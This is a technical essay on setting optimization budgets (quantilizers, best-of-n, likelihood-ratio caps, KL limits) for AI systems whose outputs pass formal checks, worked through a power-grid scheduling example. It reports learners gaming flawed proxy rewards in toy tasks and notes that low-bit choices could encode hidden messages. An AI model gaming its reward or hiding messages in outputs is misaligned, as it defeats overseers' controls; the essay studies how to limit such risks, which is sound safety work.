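# Setting optimization budgets from base-rate harm and required task performance

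## What is an optimization budget, and why would a formally checked output need one?

An optimization budget is a limit on how hard an AI system may search for a high-scoring output. The system starts from a trusted source of outputs, such as a model that imitates human experts, and the budget caps how far the system's choices may stray from what that source would produce. With a budget of zero, the system can only imitate the source, while a large budget lets it search thousands of candidates and choose the one that scores highest.

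An optimization budget matters most for systems whose outputs must also pass a formal check, a machine-checked test that an output meets a written safety specification. These systems still need a budget because the check covers only what is in the specification. For example, a computer can prove that a plan for the electricity grid breaks none of the safety rules, but some plans that pass will still do harm the rules don't cover. The more passing plans a system searches to find the cheapest, the more likely it may be to choose a harmful one.

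### What the check guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for formal checks of this kind, with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain that description is. A safety specification describes, in the world model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof that the output meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least a sound bound on the probability that it fails to. Nobody has to understand or trust the AI that proposed the output. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one.

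A proof of safety relative to the world model may not hold in the real world if the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step. A proof that covers n steps then guarantees safety in the real world only with probability (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million and n is a million, that probability is about 37%, even if the proof is flawless.

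The specification is also a weak point. The same paper ranks specifications from 0 (none at all) to 7 (everything humans might want, in every context), and hand-written rules for a few tractable properties are at level 3. Any specification below level 7 leaves a *specification gap*, meaning the harms an output can cause while still passing the formal check, whether because a rule is missing or because the world model is wrong.

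Better AI has made proofs easier to produce without closing this gap. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the Safeguarded AI programme, which builds tools for formal checking. In November 2025, the agency gave up its plan to fund specialised AI for this work because it expected general-purpose models to pick up many of the skills by default (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann expects that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which means people would rely most on the parts that no proof covers.

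### A schedule that passes and still does harm

Electricity grids make a realistic worked example. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the first version of the ARIA thesis, listed grid balancing among the possible early demonstrations. Suppose an AI draws up schedules that fix which power stations run and how much each one generates. The formal check requires that supply meets forecast demand, no line carries more than its rating, every voltage stays within limits, and enough spare capacity stands ready to replace the largest station. The AI chooses the cheapest schedule that passes.

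Now suppose the specification has no rule about how quickly generators must respond when the voltage jumps. Stations that respond quickly cost money to keep running, so the cheapest schedules tend to leave them off. On most days this makes no difference. Then a fault pushes the voltage up, and nothing brings it down fast enough. Generators disconnect to avoid damage, and a region loses power even though the schedule met every constraint in the specification.

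Something similar happened on 28 April 2025, with human operators and no AI scheduler, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years, and the first caused by excess voltage. French and Spanish grid operators had followed a common protocol to damp oscillations, which worked but also raised the voltage. The voltage was still within its operational range, but on Spain's high-voltage network the permitted limit was close to the level at which generators disconnect. The rules on how conventional generators support voltage did not specify dynamic behaviour, and many renewable generators did not adjust to voltage at all. The first large group of generators tripped at 12:32:57, and 24 seconds later Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France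 and Morocco.

The blackout is only a loose parallel. Some generators and many protection settings did not follow the existing rules, and ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors. Also, nobody was searching through millions of schedules. The case is evidence that a grid can be within its written limits and still be close to collapse, which is the specification gap, but it doesn't show that harder selection makes the gap worse.

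Engineers who cannot formalise "harm" can usually find a proxy that is easier to define and measure, and that may track harm well in normal situations. In the framework paper, Dalrymple and colleagues caution that the proxy and harm may still reliably diverge once a system optimizes for the proxy, so a specification may need to be highly accurate to withstand a strong optimizer. They also require that a system be able to satisfy a specification completely. This relieves some of the optimization pressure, because the specification gives the system no reason to improve a schedule that already passes. In the grid example, though, the cost score that ranks passing schedules restores that pressure.

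Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested learners with flawed proxy rewards in three small simulated tasks. One learner had to drive a car to a finish line but was rewarded for distance to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill. A hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward did so and fell over. A pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. In all three tasks, the full optimizer earned a high proxy score but did badly at the real goal, and systems with limited selection did better at the real goal. These toy tasks included no formal check. They make the direction of the effect believable but don't provide a rate that a grid operator could use.

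### Measuring how hard a system selects

To limit selection, we need a unit to measure it in and a starting point to measure it from. The starting point is the *base distribution*, the trusted source of outputs, which assigns a probability to each possible output. If human schedulers would run a certain gas plant on three evenings out of ten, a base distribution that imitates them assigns a total probability of 0.3 to the schedules that run the plant.

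The simplest selection method, *best-of-n*, draws n outputs from the base distribution and uses the one with the highest score. Suppose one checked schedule in a billion is harmful. Suppose also the worst case, in which a harmful schedule always scores highest. Best-of-10 then picks a harmful schedule whenever at least one of its ten draws is harmful, which has a probability of very nearly ten in a billion. If scores were unrelated to harm, the probability would stay at one in a billion, and if higher-scoring schedules were safer, it would be lower. Because nobody wrote this harm down, nobody can be sure which case applies, so a cautious limit should be based on the worst case.

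The factor of ten is an upper limit for every output, harmful or not. It follows from a formula for best-of-n that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* for outputs with no tied scores. For an output y, let A be the probability that a draw from the base distribution scores no higher than y, and B the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n picks y exactly when all n draws score no higher than y and at least one of them is y, which has probability A^n − B^n. The difference A − B is y's base probability. Between 0 and 1, the slope of x^n is at most n, so A^n − B^n is at most n times A − B, which means that best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

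The number of *bits of selection* (b) is the base-2 logarithm of the largest factor by which selection can multiply any output's probability, so each extra bit doubles that factor. Best-of-10 uses log2(10), or 3.32 bits. A *likelihood-ratio cap* is a rule that no output may become more than 2^b times as likely as it is under the base distribution. It is the stricter of the two usual ways to write an optimization budget.

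A *quantilizer* achieves the same result by ranking the outputs of the base distribution by score and picking at random from the top fraction q. With 1,000 equally likely schedules and q = 1/8, it picks among the best 125, so the probability of each rises from 1/1,000 to 1/125, a factor of eight, or 3 bits. Jessica Taylor proposed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, suggests actions "weighted by how likely a human is to perform them" as a base distribution, and reports that expected cost rises by a factor of at most 1/q.

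The other common way to write a budget uses *KL divergence*, which is the average, over the selecting system's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output is than under the base distribution. For the quantilizer with q = 1/8, every output it can produce is exactly eight times as likely as before, so the average is also 3 bits. Best-of-n raises the probability by the full factor of n only at the very top of the ranking, and it makes a middling output much rarer than it was. The standard value for its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n in natural-log units. For n = 10 that is 1.40, or 2.02 bits.

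| Method | Likelihood-ratio cap (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Best-of-10 | 3.32 | 2.02 |
| Best-of-100 | 6.64 | 5.22 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/8 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/10 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

Beirami and colleagues proved that the best-of-n formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is an upper bound and sometimes a poor one. In their example, two outputs are equally likely and one is better. Best-of-10 raises the better output's probability from one half to nearly one, so the true divergence is 0.99 bits, while the formula gives 2.02. The formula is close when no single output is likely to appear twice among the n draws. Grid schedules should usually meet this condition because there are so many possible combinations. If no schedule has a base probability above one in a million, the formula's error at n = 10 is below 0.0002 in natural-log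 units.

The KL divergence and the cap are two ends of one scale, the order of a Rényi divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives best-of-n bounds for this whole family of divergences. At order 1, the Rényi divergence is the KL divergence. Higher orders put more weight on the outputs whose probability has grown most. For best-of-10, the bound is 2.40 bits at order 2 and approaches the cap of 3.32 bits as the order grows without limit.

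For rare harms, the two ends can differ enormously, because an average can hide a large increase in the probability of a single output. A scheduler might copy the base distribution faithfully except that, one time in a thousand, it issues a particular disastrous schedule whose base probability is one in a billion. Its KL divergence is under 0.02 bits, which suggests almost no optimization. But the disaster is a million times as likely as under the base distribution, which a likelihood-ratio cap would count as about 20 bits.

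### The ceiling and the floor

Choosing the size of the budget takes four inputs. The values below are illustrative and come from no real grid.

| Input | Meaning | Grid example |
|---|---|---|
| Base harm rate, p0 | Probability that one output drawn from the base distribution, and passing the formal check, causes the harm | One in a billion |
| Number of decisions, N | Outputs the system will select and act on over the deployment | 1,000,000 |
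| Harm tolerance, T | Highest acceptable probability that the harm occurs at least once over the whole deployment | 1% |
| Base success rate, s | Probability that one checked output from the base distribution does the task well enough | 1% |

Here the harm is a large blackout, and a decision is one schedule. A system that issues a schedule every five minutes issues a million in about nine and a half years. Both p0 and s describe outputs that have already passed the check, so the budget counts only the selection the system then makes among passing schedules.

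With no selection, a million decisions that each have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing the blackout give about a 0.1% chance that it ever happens. The operator tolerates 1%, so selection could multiply the base harm rate roughly tenfold before exceeding that limit. This factor sets the ceiling on bits.

But a scheduler that never selects is of little use, since 99 of every 100 schedules it issues fall short of what the task needs. Favouring the good schedules takes bits, so the task sets a minimum for the budget, while the harm tolerance sets a maximum. The minimum may be higher than the maximum. The grid operator can accept about a tenfold increase in risk, but only one schedule in a hundred is good enough for the task.

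## How does a tolerated chance of harm become a number of bits?

The ceiling depends on three of the four inputs, p0, N and T. For a single schedule, a likelihood-ratio cap of b bits multiplies the probability of each harmful schedule, and therefore their total probability, by at most 2^b. That total starts at p0, so after selection it is at most 2^b·p0, even if nobody knows which schedules are harmful.

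The full factor of 2^b is a plausible worst case, which happens only if the system favours every harmful schedule as strongly as the cap permits. *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey et al., 2019) finds that, under mild conditions, an AI that maximises risk-adjusted return is disproportionately likely to pick an unethical strategy, even if few of the available strategies are unethical. The exception is when its objective allows enough for that risk. The grid scheduler has a similar problem because the voltage rule is missing.

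Now take all N schedules. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of a blackout over the whole deployment is at most N·2^b·p0. The operator wants this to be no more than T. Solving for b gives the budget:

b ≤ log2(T / (N·p0))

In the grid example, dividing a 1% tolerance among a million schedules leaves a tolerance of one in 100 million for each. That is ten times p0, so the budget is log2(10), or 3.32 bits. Best-of-10 uses the whole budget, and so does a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth. If the ratio T/(N·p0) were 7.5, best-of-n would have to round n down to 7, while a quantilizer could still use the whole budget by setting q to 1/7.5.

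Adding up the chances doesn't require the schedules to be independent. If they were, the worst-case chance of a blackout at the full budget would be 0.995% instead of 1%, and the operator could have 3.33 bits instead of 3.32, a gain too small to justify the extra assumption. The base harm rate also doesn't have to be the same for every schedule. Suppose all of the danger falls on 10,000 schedules issued during storms, each with a base harm rate of one in 10 million. The sum is the same as for a million schedules at one in a billion, and so is the budget. The sum leaves out any harm that several schedules cause jointly when each would be harmless alone, so that harm has to be accounted for separately.

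### What moves the budget

Because of the logarithm, multiplying T, N or p0 by a given factor changes the budget by a fixed number of bits. Doubling T adds one bit, and doubling N or p0 subtracts one. A tenfold change in any of them moves the budget by 3.32 bits, which is the entire budget in the grid example.

| Change to the grid example | T/(N·p0) | Budget (bits) | Largest best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
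| None | 10 | 3.32 | 10 |
| T rises to 10% | 100 | 6.64 | 100 |
| T falls to 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| N falls to 100,000 | 100 | 6.64 | 100 |
| N rises to 10 million | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p0 falls to one in 10 billion | 100 | 6.64 | 100 |
| p0 rises to one in 100 million | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| N rises to 10 million and p0 to one in 100 million | 0.1 | −3.32 | None |

N looks like the easiest of the three to change, but reducing it may not increase the number of bits allowed. If the operator issued a schedule every hour instead of every five minutes, there would be a twelfth as many decisions, which would add 3.58 bits if the base harm rate per schedule stayed the same. But each schedule would cover twelve times as much operating time, and if that made its base harm rate twelve times as high, there would be no gain.

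p0 is the input most likely to be badly wrong, because it is an estimate of something that may never have happened. A 1,000-fold error in p0 would shift the budget by ten bits, three times the budget itself.

A negative budget means that even unselected outputs, which a budget of zero permits, are too risky. In the last row of the table, ten million unselected schedules have about a 9.5% chance of causing a blackout if they are independent, but the tolerance is 1%. No system can satisfy a negative cap, because it would have to make every output less likely than it is under the base distribution, and the probabilities would then add up to less than one. The operator has to issue fewer schedules, find a safer base distribution, write a better check, or accept a higher T.

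### Counting the formal check

Discarding schedules that fail a check is also a form of selection. Suppose that 1% of the schedules the imitation model produces pass. If the system discards the rest, each passing schedule becomes 100 times as likely as it was before checking, which takes log2(100), or about 6.64 bits. As with a quantilizer, the KL divergence is the same number. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) gives the general rule that restricting a distribution to an event produces a KL divergence equal to the logarithm of one over the event's probability.

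As long as the harm rate and the bits are both measured from the same distribution, the check alone doesn't use twice the operator's budget, even though it seems to.

Suppose that one raw schedule in 100 billion (10^−11) is harmful and would also pass the check. Since only 1% of raw schedules pass, this is one in a billion (10^−9) of the passing ones, which is the p0 of the grid example. The budget measured from the raw distribution is a factor of 1,000, or 9.97 bits. The check uses a factor of 100, which leaves a factor of 10, or 3.32 bits. If the budget is measured from the checked distribution instead, it is 3.32 bits from the start, and the check uses none of it. Finding one passing schedule takes about 100 raw draws, so best-of-10 among passing schedules takes about 1,000.

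Mixing the two methods can be dangerous. An engineer might use the raw figure of one in 100 billion but count only the selection that happens after the check. The formula would then give 9.97 bits, which would allow the system to pick the best of 1,000 schedules that pass the check. In the worst case, one schedule in a million would cause a blackout, and the chance of at least one blackout over a million independent schedules would be about 63%. The opposite mistake is to subtract the check's 6.64 bits from a budget already based on checked schedules. That gives −3.32 bits, and the operator would shut down a system that meets its limit.

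The check lowers p0. Suppose one raw schedule in a million is harmful, and the check passes one in 100,000 harmful schedules and about one in 100 harmless ones. The harm rate among the schedules that pass is then about one in a billion. That is 1,000 times lower than the raw rate, rather than 100,000 times, because the check also rejects most harmless schedules. If it rejected harmful and harmless schedules equally often, the harm rate would stay the same, however many it rejected.

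All of this assumes that the check only filters draws from the base distribution. An AI might instead repair a failing schedule until it passes, or construct one to pass the check. Such a schedule could be far more than 100 times as likely to come from this system as from the base distribution, and any such increase has to count against the budget too.

### What the same number of bits allows as a KL limit

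Engineers often limit KL divergence when they train language models. This limit is in bits, like the cap, but a KL limit of 3.32 bits allows a very different harm rate from a cap of 3.32 bits.

To see how different, sort all outputs into harmful and harmless and ignore every other detail. Discarding detail can only make two distributions harder to tell apart, so the KL divergence between the sorted versions is no larger than between the originals. Let r be the harm rate after selection and d the limit in nats, the natural-log unit (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Then:

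r·ln(r/p0) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − r)/(1 − p0)) ≤ d

*On the Relationship Between Information-Theoretic Privacy Metrics And Probabilistic Information Privacy* (2023) derives the inequality this way. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, use the same step for a wide family of divergences and argue that it gives the best possible bound for a single event. A system can reach the bound by making all harmful outputs more likely by one factor and all harmless outputs less likely by another.

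A limit of 3.32 bits is 2.30 nats. If r is 13% and p0 is one in a billion, the first term is 0.13 × ln(130 million), or about 2.43, and the second is about −0.12. Their sum is 2.31, almost exactly the limit. So a system could keep to the KL limit and still cause a blackout with about 13% of its schedules, which is 13 million times the operator's allowance of one in 100 million. At one schedule every five minutes, it would cause a blackout about every 40 minutes.

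The operator could instead choose a smaller KL limit, but holding r to one in 100 million would require a limit of about 1.4 × 10^−8 nats, which leaves almost no room for selection. Best-of-10 has a KL divergence of up to 1.40 nats, about 100 million times as much, even though its harm rate is within the operator's allowance. Putting the base success rate s into the same inequality shows that the smaller limit would let the system raise the share of good schedules from 1% to only about 1.002%, compared with 10% under a likelihood-ratio cap of 10.

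A KL limit only weakly constrains rare large shifts, because KL divergence is an average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calculates the divergence such a shift produces. If a system produces one particular output a small fraction α of the time and otherwise copies the base distribution, the divergence is roughly α·ln(α/q), where q is that output's much smaller base probability. This stays small because α is small and the logarithm grows slowly. The table gives the smallest cap and the smallest KL limit that would permit each harm rate when p0 is one in a billion.

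| Harm rate after selection | Expected blackouts in a million schedules | Likelihood-ratio cap (bits) | KL limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 million | 0.01 | 3.32 | 0.00000002 |
| One in a million | 1 | 9.97 | 0.000009 |
| One in 10,000 | 100 | 16.61 | 0.0015 |
| One in 100 | 10,000 | 23.25 | 0.22 |
| 13% | 130,000 | 26.95 | 3.32 |

A safer base distribution does little to reduce the worst-case harm rate under a KL limit. If p0 fell a thousandfold, to one in a trillion, the worst-case rate under a cap would also fall a thousandfold, but under a 3.32-bit KL limit it would fall only from 13% to about 9.5%.

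The worst case can also arise without an adversary. Beirami and colleagues give the standard solution for a system that trades its average score against KL divergence, which is to multiply each output's base probability by an exponential function of its score, then rescale. Suppose a flaw in the cost score gives every harmful schedule the same high score and every other schedule the same low score. The system with the best average score under a 3.32-bit KL limit is then the worst-case system, which causes a blackout 13% of the time.

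Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, are more favourable to KL limits, writing that very bad outcomes which are unlikely under the base policy remain very unlikely. For a one-in-a-billion event, this is true only if the limit is small compared with ln(1 billion), or 20.7 nats, and even then the probability may be far above the one in 100 million that the operator tolerates. In their experiments, a language model played a teacher and earned reward for positive sentiment in a student's replies. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing, because empty replies from the student earned a neutral score. A budget of 20 nats could raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to about 97%, and 10 nats, the other budget they tried, could raise it to about 52%. Cohen and colleagues are right that an outcome which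 is impossible under the base distribution stays impossible under any finite KL limit, but the outcomes in the specification gap are rare, not impossible.

Raising the Rényi order from KL divergence towards the cap narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. At order 2, a bound from Liu and colleagues implies that a 3.32-bit limit allows a harm rate of at most about one in 10,500. This is much lower than 13%, but still about 9,500 times the operator's allowance.

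If an operator can't enforce the cap on every output, a small allowance for violations is more useful than switching to KL divergence. Let γ be the intended cap, written as a factor. The total excess is the sum of the amounts by which outputs' probabilities exceed γ times their base probabilities. Liu and colleagues prove that the harm rate is at most γ·p0 plus this total excess. The grid operator could set γ to 8, which makes γ·p0 eight in a billion, and tolerate a total excess of two in a billion without exceeding the harm tolerance of ten in a billion. The excess has to be this small because, in the worst case, all of it falls on harmful schedules.

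### Harms of different sizes

So far, a schedule has either caused the blackout or not. Real harms vary in size, and the derivation still works if expected loss takes the place of p0. Let L0 be the average loss from one checked draw from the base distribution, with harmless outputs counting as zero. A cap multiplies the probability of each loss by at most 2^b, so it multiplies the average loss by at most 2^b too. If the operator can tolerate an expected total loss of M over the deployment, the budget is:

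b ≤ log2(M / (N·L0))

Suppose a large blackout costs €1 billion and results from one schedule in a billion, so it adds €1 to the average loss per schedule, L0. A 1% chance of the blackout is an expected loss of €10 million, so the budget is log2(€10 million/€1 million), the same 3.32 bits as before. Local outages cost €1 million each and result from one schedule in a million, so including them adds another €1 per schedule and doubles L0. If the operator still tolerates an expected loss of only €10 million, the budget falls by one bit to 2.32, or best-of-5.

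Expected loss treats a thousand local outages as equivalent to one large blackout, but the operator may not consider them equivalent. The operator can instead set a separate tolerance for each size of harm, calculate a budget for each, and use the smallest as a single cap that covers them all.

The factor of 2^b can be too pessimistic when losses are common. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the exact worst case using conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. If selection can make any outcome at most ten times as likely, the worst possible average loss is the average over the worst tenth of base outcomes. When losses are rare enough to all fall within that tenth, this average is ten times L0. But if every schedule caused the same €2 of wear on equipment, the worst tenth would also average €2, and selection could not raise the average loss.

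The operator also has to count losses without subtracting unrecorded benefits. Carey extends the quantilizer's guarantee to cases where the part of the outcome that the score ignores can be a gain or a loss. Suppose this part averages a net loss of €2 per schedule but can be a gain of up to €8. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth could then lose an average of €92 per schedule, rather than €20 (ten times the average), if the nine-tenths it discards all have €8 gains. If the gains have no upper limit, there is no guarantee.

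The gap between the two kinds of limit is just as wide for losses. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) gives the KL version of the worst case, the entropic value at risk, which is never lower than the conditional value at risk at the same setting. For the €1 billion blackout alone, a cap of 3.32 bits limits the expected loss to €10 per schedule, while a KL limit of the same size allows about €130 million.

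That figure assumes that losses have a maximum. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) extends the harmful-or-harmless inequality to averages of any quantity between 0 and 1, so it applies to graded losses if the operator rescales them to make the largest equal to 1. If losses have no maximum, a KL limit may allow arbitrarily high averages, however small the limit is. Kwa and colleagues prove this for heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve. For example, a distribution can give losses above some large size t a total probability of c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the average, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

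The theorem is about rewards, but the same mathematics applies to losses. A likelihood-ratio cap still keeps the average loss at or below 2^b·L0 if L0 is finite. If the loss distribution has a heavy tail, though, much of L0 may come from blackouts larger than any on record.

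## How do budgets add up over many decisions?

The formula N·p0·2^b adds up the risks of individual schedules. This works if a single schedule causes the blackout and the base harm rate is at most p0 no matter which schedules came before. The cap then limits each schedule's harm rate in every situation the system reaches.

Selection can change how often dangerous situations arise, so a harm rate of p0 on average isn't enough. Suppose human schedulers load a certain power line heavily in one schedule out of ten. The line is hot when the last three schedules have all loaded it heavily, and a blackout is possible only then. If these choices are independent, the line is hot a thousandth of the time. If one schedule in a million causes a blackout while the line is hot, the average over all schedules is one in a billion, which is p0 in the grid example. But a cap of 3.32 bits lets the system load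 the line heavily every time, so the line stays hot. If the harmful schedules are among those that load the line heavily, they also become ten times as likely. The harm rate could then reach one in 100,000, which is 1,000 times the operator's allowance, without any schedule exceeding the cap.

### When several decisions cause the harm together

Now suppose that no single schedule can cause the blackout, but ten schedules in a row can if each contributes the right piece. Each piece has a base probability of 1%, given that the earlier pieces are in place, so the probability of all ten is 0.01^10, or 10^−20.

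A cap of 3.32 bits per schedule lets the system make each piece ten times as likely. These factors multiply over ten schedules, so the probability of the whole sequence can rise by a factor of 10^10, from 10^−20 to 10^−10. An engineer who applied the factor of ten only once would get 10^−19, which is too low by a factor of a billion. A cap of 6.64 bits per schedule lets the system make each piece 100 times as likely, which raises it from 1% to 100% and can make the blackout certain.

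The ten schedules could start almost anywhere in the deployment, which gives about a million opportunities. At 3.32 bits per schedule, the total risk from this harm is therefore at most a million times 10^−10, or 0.01%, well below the 1% tolerance. For a harm with m pieces and a joint base probability of p_m, the limit per decision is:

b ≤ (1/m)·log2(T / (N·p_m))

For the ten-piece blackout, this comes to 3.99 bits. A cap can protect much less against a harm whose pieces are each more likely, even if the joint probability is the same. Twenty pieces at 10% each also have a joint probability of 10^−20, but a cap of 3.32 bits can make all of them certain. In general, a cap of b bits per decision lets a system produce any sequence, however long, in which every step has a base probability of at least 2^−b.

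In an extreme case, human schedulers choose at random between two identical power stations. One bit of optimization per schedule is enough to determine every choice, and a million choices can encode any message a million bits long. The message does no harm unless something acts on it, such as another computer that reads the log of schedules as instructions. But a budget that only adds up the risks of single schedules would leave out this risk.

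### A limit on the whole sequence

The operator can't list the harms that several schedules might cause together, because the specification gap consists of harms nobody wrote down. A limit on the whole sequence covers these harms without requiring the operator to list them.

The chain rule for KL divergence connects the two kinds of limit. Let d_t be the KL divergence of decision t from the base distribution, given everything that came before it. The divergence of the whole sequence is then the average, over the sequences that the selecting system produces, of the sum of these terms:

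D(sequence) = E[d_1 + d_2 + … + d_N]

Likelihood-ratio caps add up similarly, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A million schedules, each capped at 3.32 bits, can use up to 3.32 million bits in total.

A cap on the whole sequence treats the entire deployment as a single output. The sequence may become at most ten times as likely, so the budget is again 3.32 bits, but for all million schedules together. If the system spread these bits evenly, it could raise the probability of any one schedule by only about 0.00023%.

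As an intermediate option, the operator can treat each day's 288 schedules as one output if schedules can combine to cause harm only within a single day and the day's base harm rate holds whatever happened on earlier days. The operator then divides both the base risk and the tolerance among the same number of days, so their ratio is still ten.

| The 3.32 bits cover | Average bits per schedule | Total bits over the deployment | Harms that the limit covers |
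|---|---|---|---|
| Each schedule | 3.32 | 3.32 million | Those that one schedule causes alone |
| Each day | 0.0115 | About 11,500 | Those that build up within a day |
| The whole deployment | 0.0000033 | 3.32 | All of them |

Covering more harms lowers performance, and the loss grows with the length of the sequence. Suppose schedules drawn from the base distribution have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Picking every schedule from the top eighth gives an average score of 0.94, but it can make a harmful pair of schedules 64 times as likely. Picking the pair from the top eighth of all pairs, ranked by total score, limits that factor to eight and gives an average score of 0.83. For 100 schedules, picking from the top eighth of whole sequences gives an average score of about 0.55, slightly above the base distribution's 0.5.

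Carey took the whole-sequence approach in the three simulated tasks, ranking complete episodes of play instead of single moves. In the hopping-robot task, the learner that imitated the top 1% of 3,835 episodes did much better than one that imitated them all. But in the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The scarcity of complete episodes is also a practical difficulty. The pinball data came from 380 games, so the top 1% is about four games.

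### Limiting how often each state occurs

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended quantilization to sequential decisions in a different way. Her method, *quantilal control*, limits how much more often each state occurs than it would under the base policy. It models the task as a finite Markov decision process, in which the world is in one of a fixed list of states and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty. The designer knows only that no penalty is negative and that the average penalty under the base policy is at most 1.

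The system looks for the policy with the best guaranteed score, which is its average reward minus η times its average penalty, where η sets how heavily penalties count. In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state whose share of the time has grown by the largest factor. The guaranteed score is therefore:

average reward − η × (largest factor by which any state has become more common)

This factor is the same kind of ratio that a likelihood-ratio cap limits, but for the time spent in each state. In the hot-line example, limiting the factor to ten would let the line be hot up to 1% of the time, instead of permanently. If the model also counts the blackout as a state, the blackout's frequency can rise at most tenfold from its average of one in a billion. The formula N·p0·2^b then holds even when p0 is only an average.

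In exchange, the designer has to assume that costs belong to states and add up over time. The ten-piece blackout violates this assumption if the state describes only the grid's present condition. The operator could fix this by including the last ten schedules in the state. The state with all ten pieces in place would then have a base frequency of 10^−20. A limit of ten would keep its frequency to at most 10^−19, while a cap on each schedule would allow up to 10^−10. But someone has to decide how far back the record goes, and a longer record means many more states.

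The number of states also makes the method hard to use on a real grid. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proves that a computer can find the best policy exactly in polynomial time if future rewards lose value at a constant rate. Her earlier algorithm could only approximate that policy, though to any accuracy. But the running time is polynomial in the size of the model, which includes every state, and a grid with a hundred generators that are each on or off already has about 10^30 states.

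### Anchored Decoding

A language model's response is also a sequence of decisions. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) implements a budget for the whole sequence, aiming to stop models from reproducing copyrighted books. The method pairs a strong model, whose training data may include such books, with a weaker safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The safe model is the base distribution, and a global limit K caps the whole response's KL divergence from it, in nats.

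The models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the method finds the distribution closest to the strong model's that stays within the current allowance. This distribution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities. The method uses the strong model's distribution unchanged if it is already within the allowance, and the safe model's if the allowance is zero.

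Each token adds k to the allowance, where k is K divided by the maximum number of tokens, and any unused allowance carries forward. With k = 1, if the first three tokens use 0.2 nats each, the fourth may use up to 3.4.

We can prove by induction that this rule keeps the total within K. The first token can use at most k. If the first t tokens have used at most t·k, the next can use only what remains of (t + 1)·k, so the total stays within (t + 1)·k. By the last token the total is at most K, so by the chain rule the divergence of the whole response is also at most K. The rule accounts only for how much earlier tokens have used. It never raises K in response to results, and doing so would need a separate justification.

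Some prompts, such as the opening of a famous novel, are likely to trigger a memorised continuation, and He and colleagues found that copying is concentrated early in a response. Their method therefore reduces the allowance at the start. It finds the five prompt tokens with the highest ratio of strong-model to safe-model probability, averages the logarithms of those ratios, and subtracts the average from the allowance. The safe model writes alone until the accumulating allowance has offset the amount subtracted.

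They tested six pairs of models on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels, with responses of up to 200 tokens and values of k from 0.1 to 20. The method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the strong and safe models while keeping the text nearly as fluent and accurate as the strong model's. For the pair of TinyComma 1.8B (safe) and Llama 3.1 70B (strong), the table compares the best scores among settings that closed at least 75% of the gap.

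| Method | Fluency (out of 5) | Factual claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 3.0 | 9% |
| TokenSwap, the strongest rival method | 3.77 | 44% |
| Anchored Decoding | 4.02 | 53% |

Generation was about 1.1 times slower than with the strong model alone. Carrying the allowance forward gave a better trade-off between copying and quality than fixing the allowance per token or making it all available from the start.

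The harm in these experiments was copied text, and the same guarantee would be too weak to prevent a catastrophe such as a blackout. Even the strictest setting, k = 0.1, gives a K of 20 nats, enough to make a one-in-a-billion event almost certain. The guarantee is more useful against copying because a long passage is far less likely than one in a billion under a model that was not trained on it. If the safe model gave each token of a 200-token passage a 10% chance, the passage would have a base probability of 10^−200. With a K of 20 nats, the KL limit would still allow the system to produce it about 4% of the time.

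He and colleagues also built a likelihood-ratio version, which also carries its allowance forward. A limit of 20 nats makes any response at most 485 million times as likely, which leaves the passage's probability below 10^−191. In their tests, this version had a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factual accuracy. They mainly use KL divergence because courts judge copying by the overall similarity of two works, so a worst-case limit seemed too strict. That reason doesn't apply to blackouts, because one event is enough to cause the harm.

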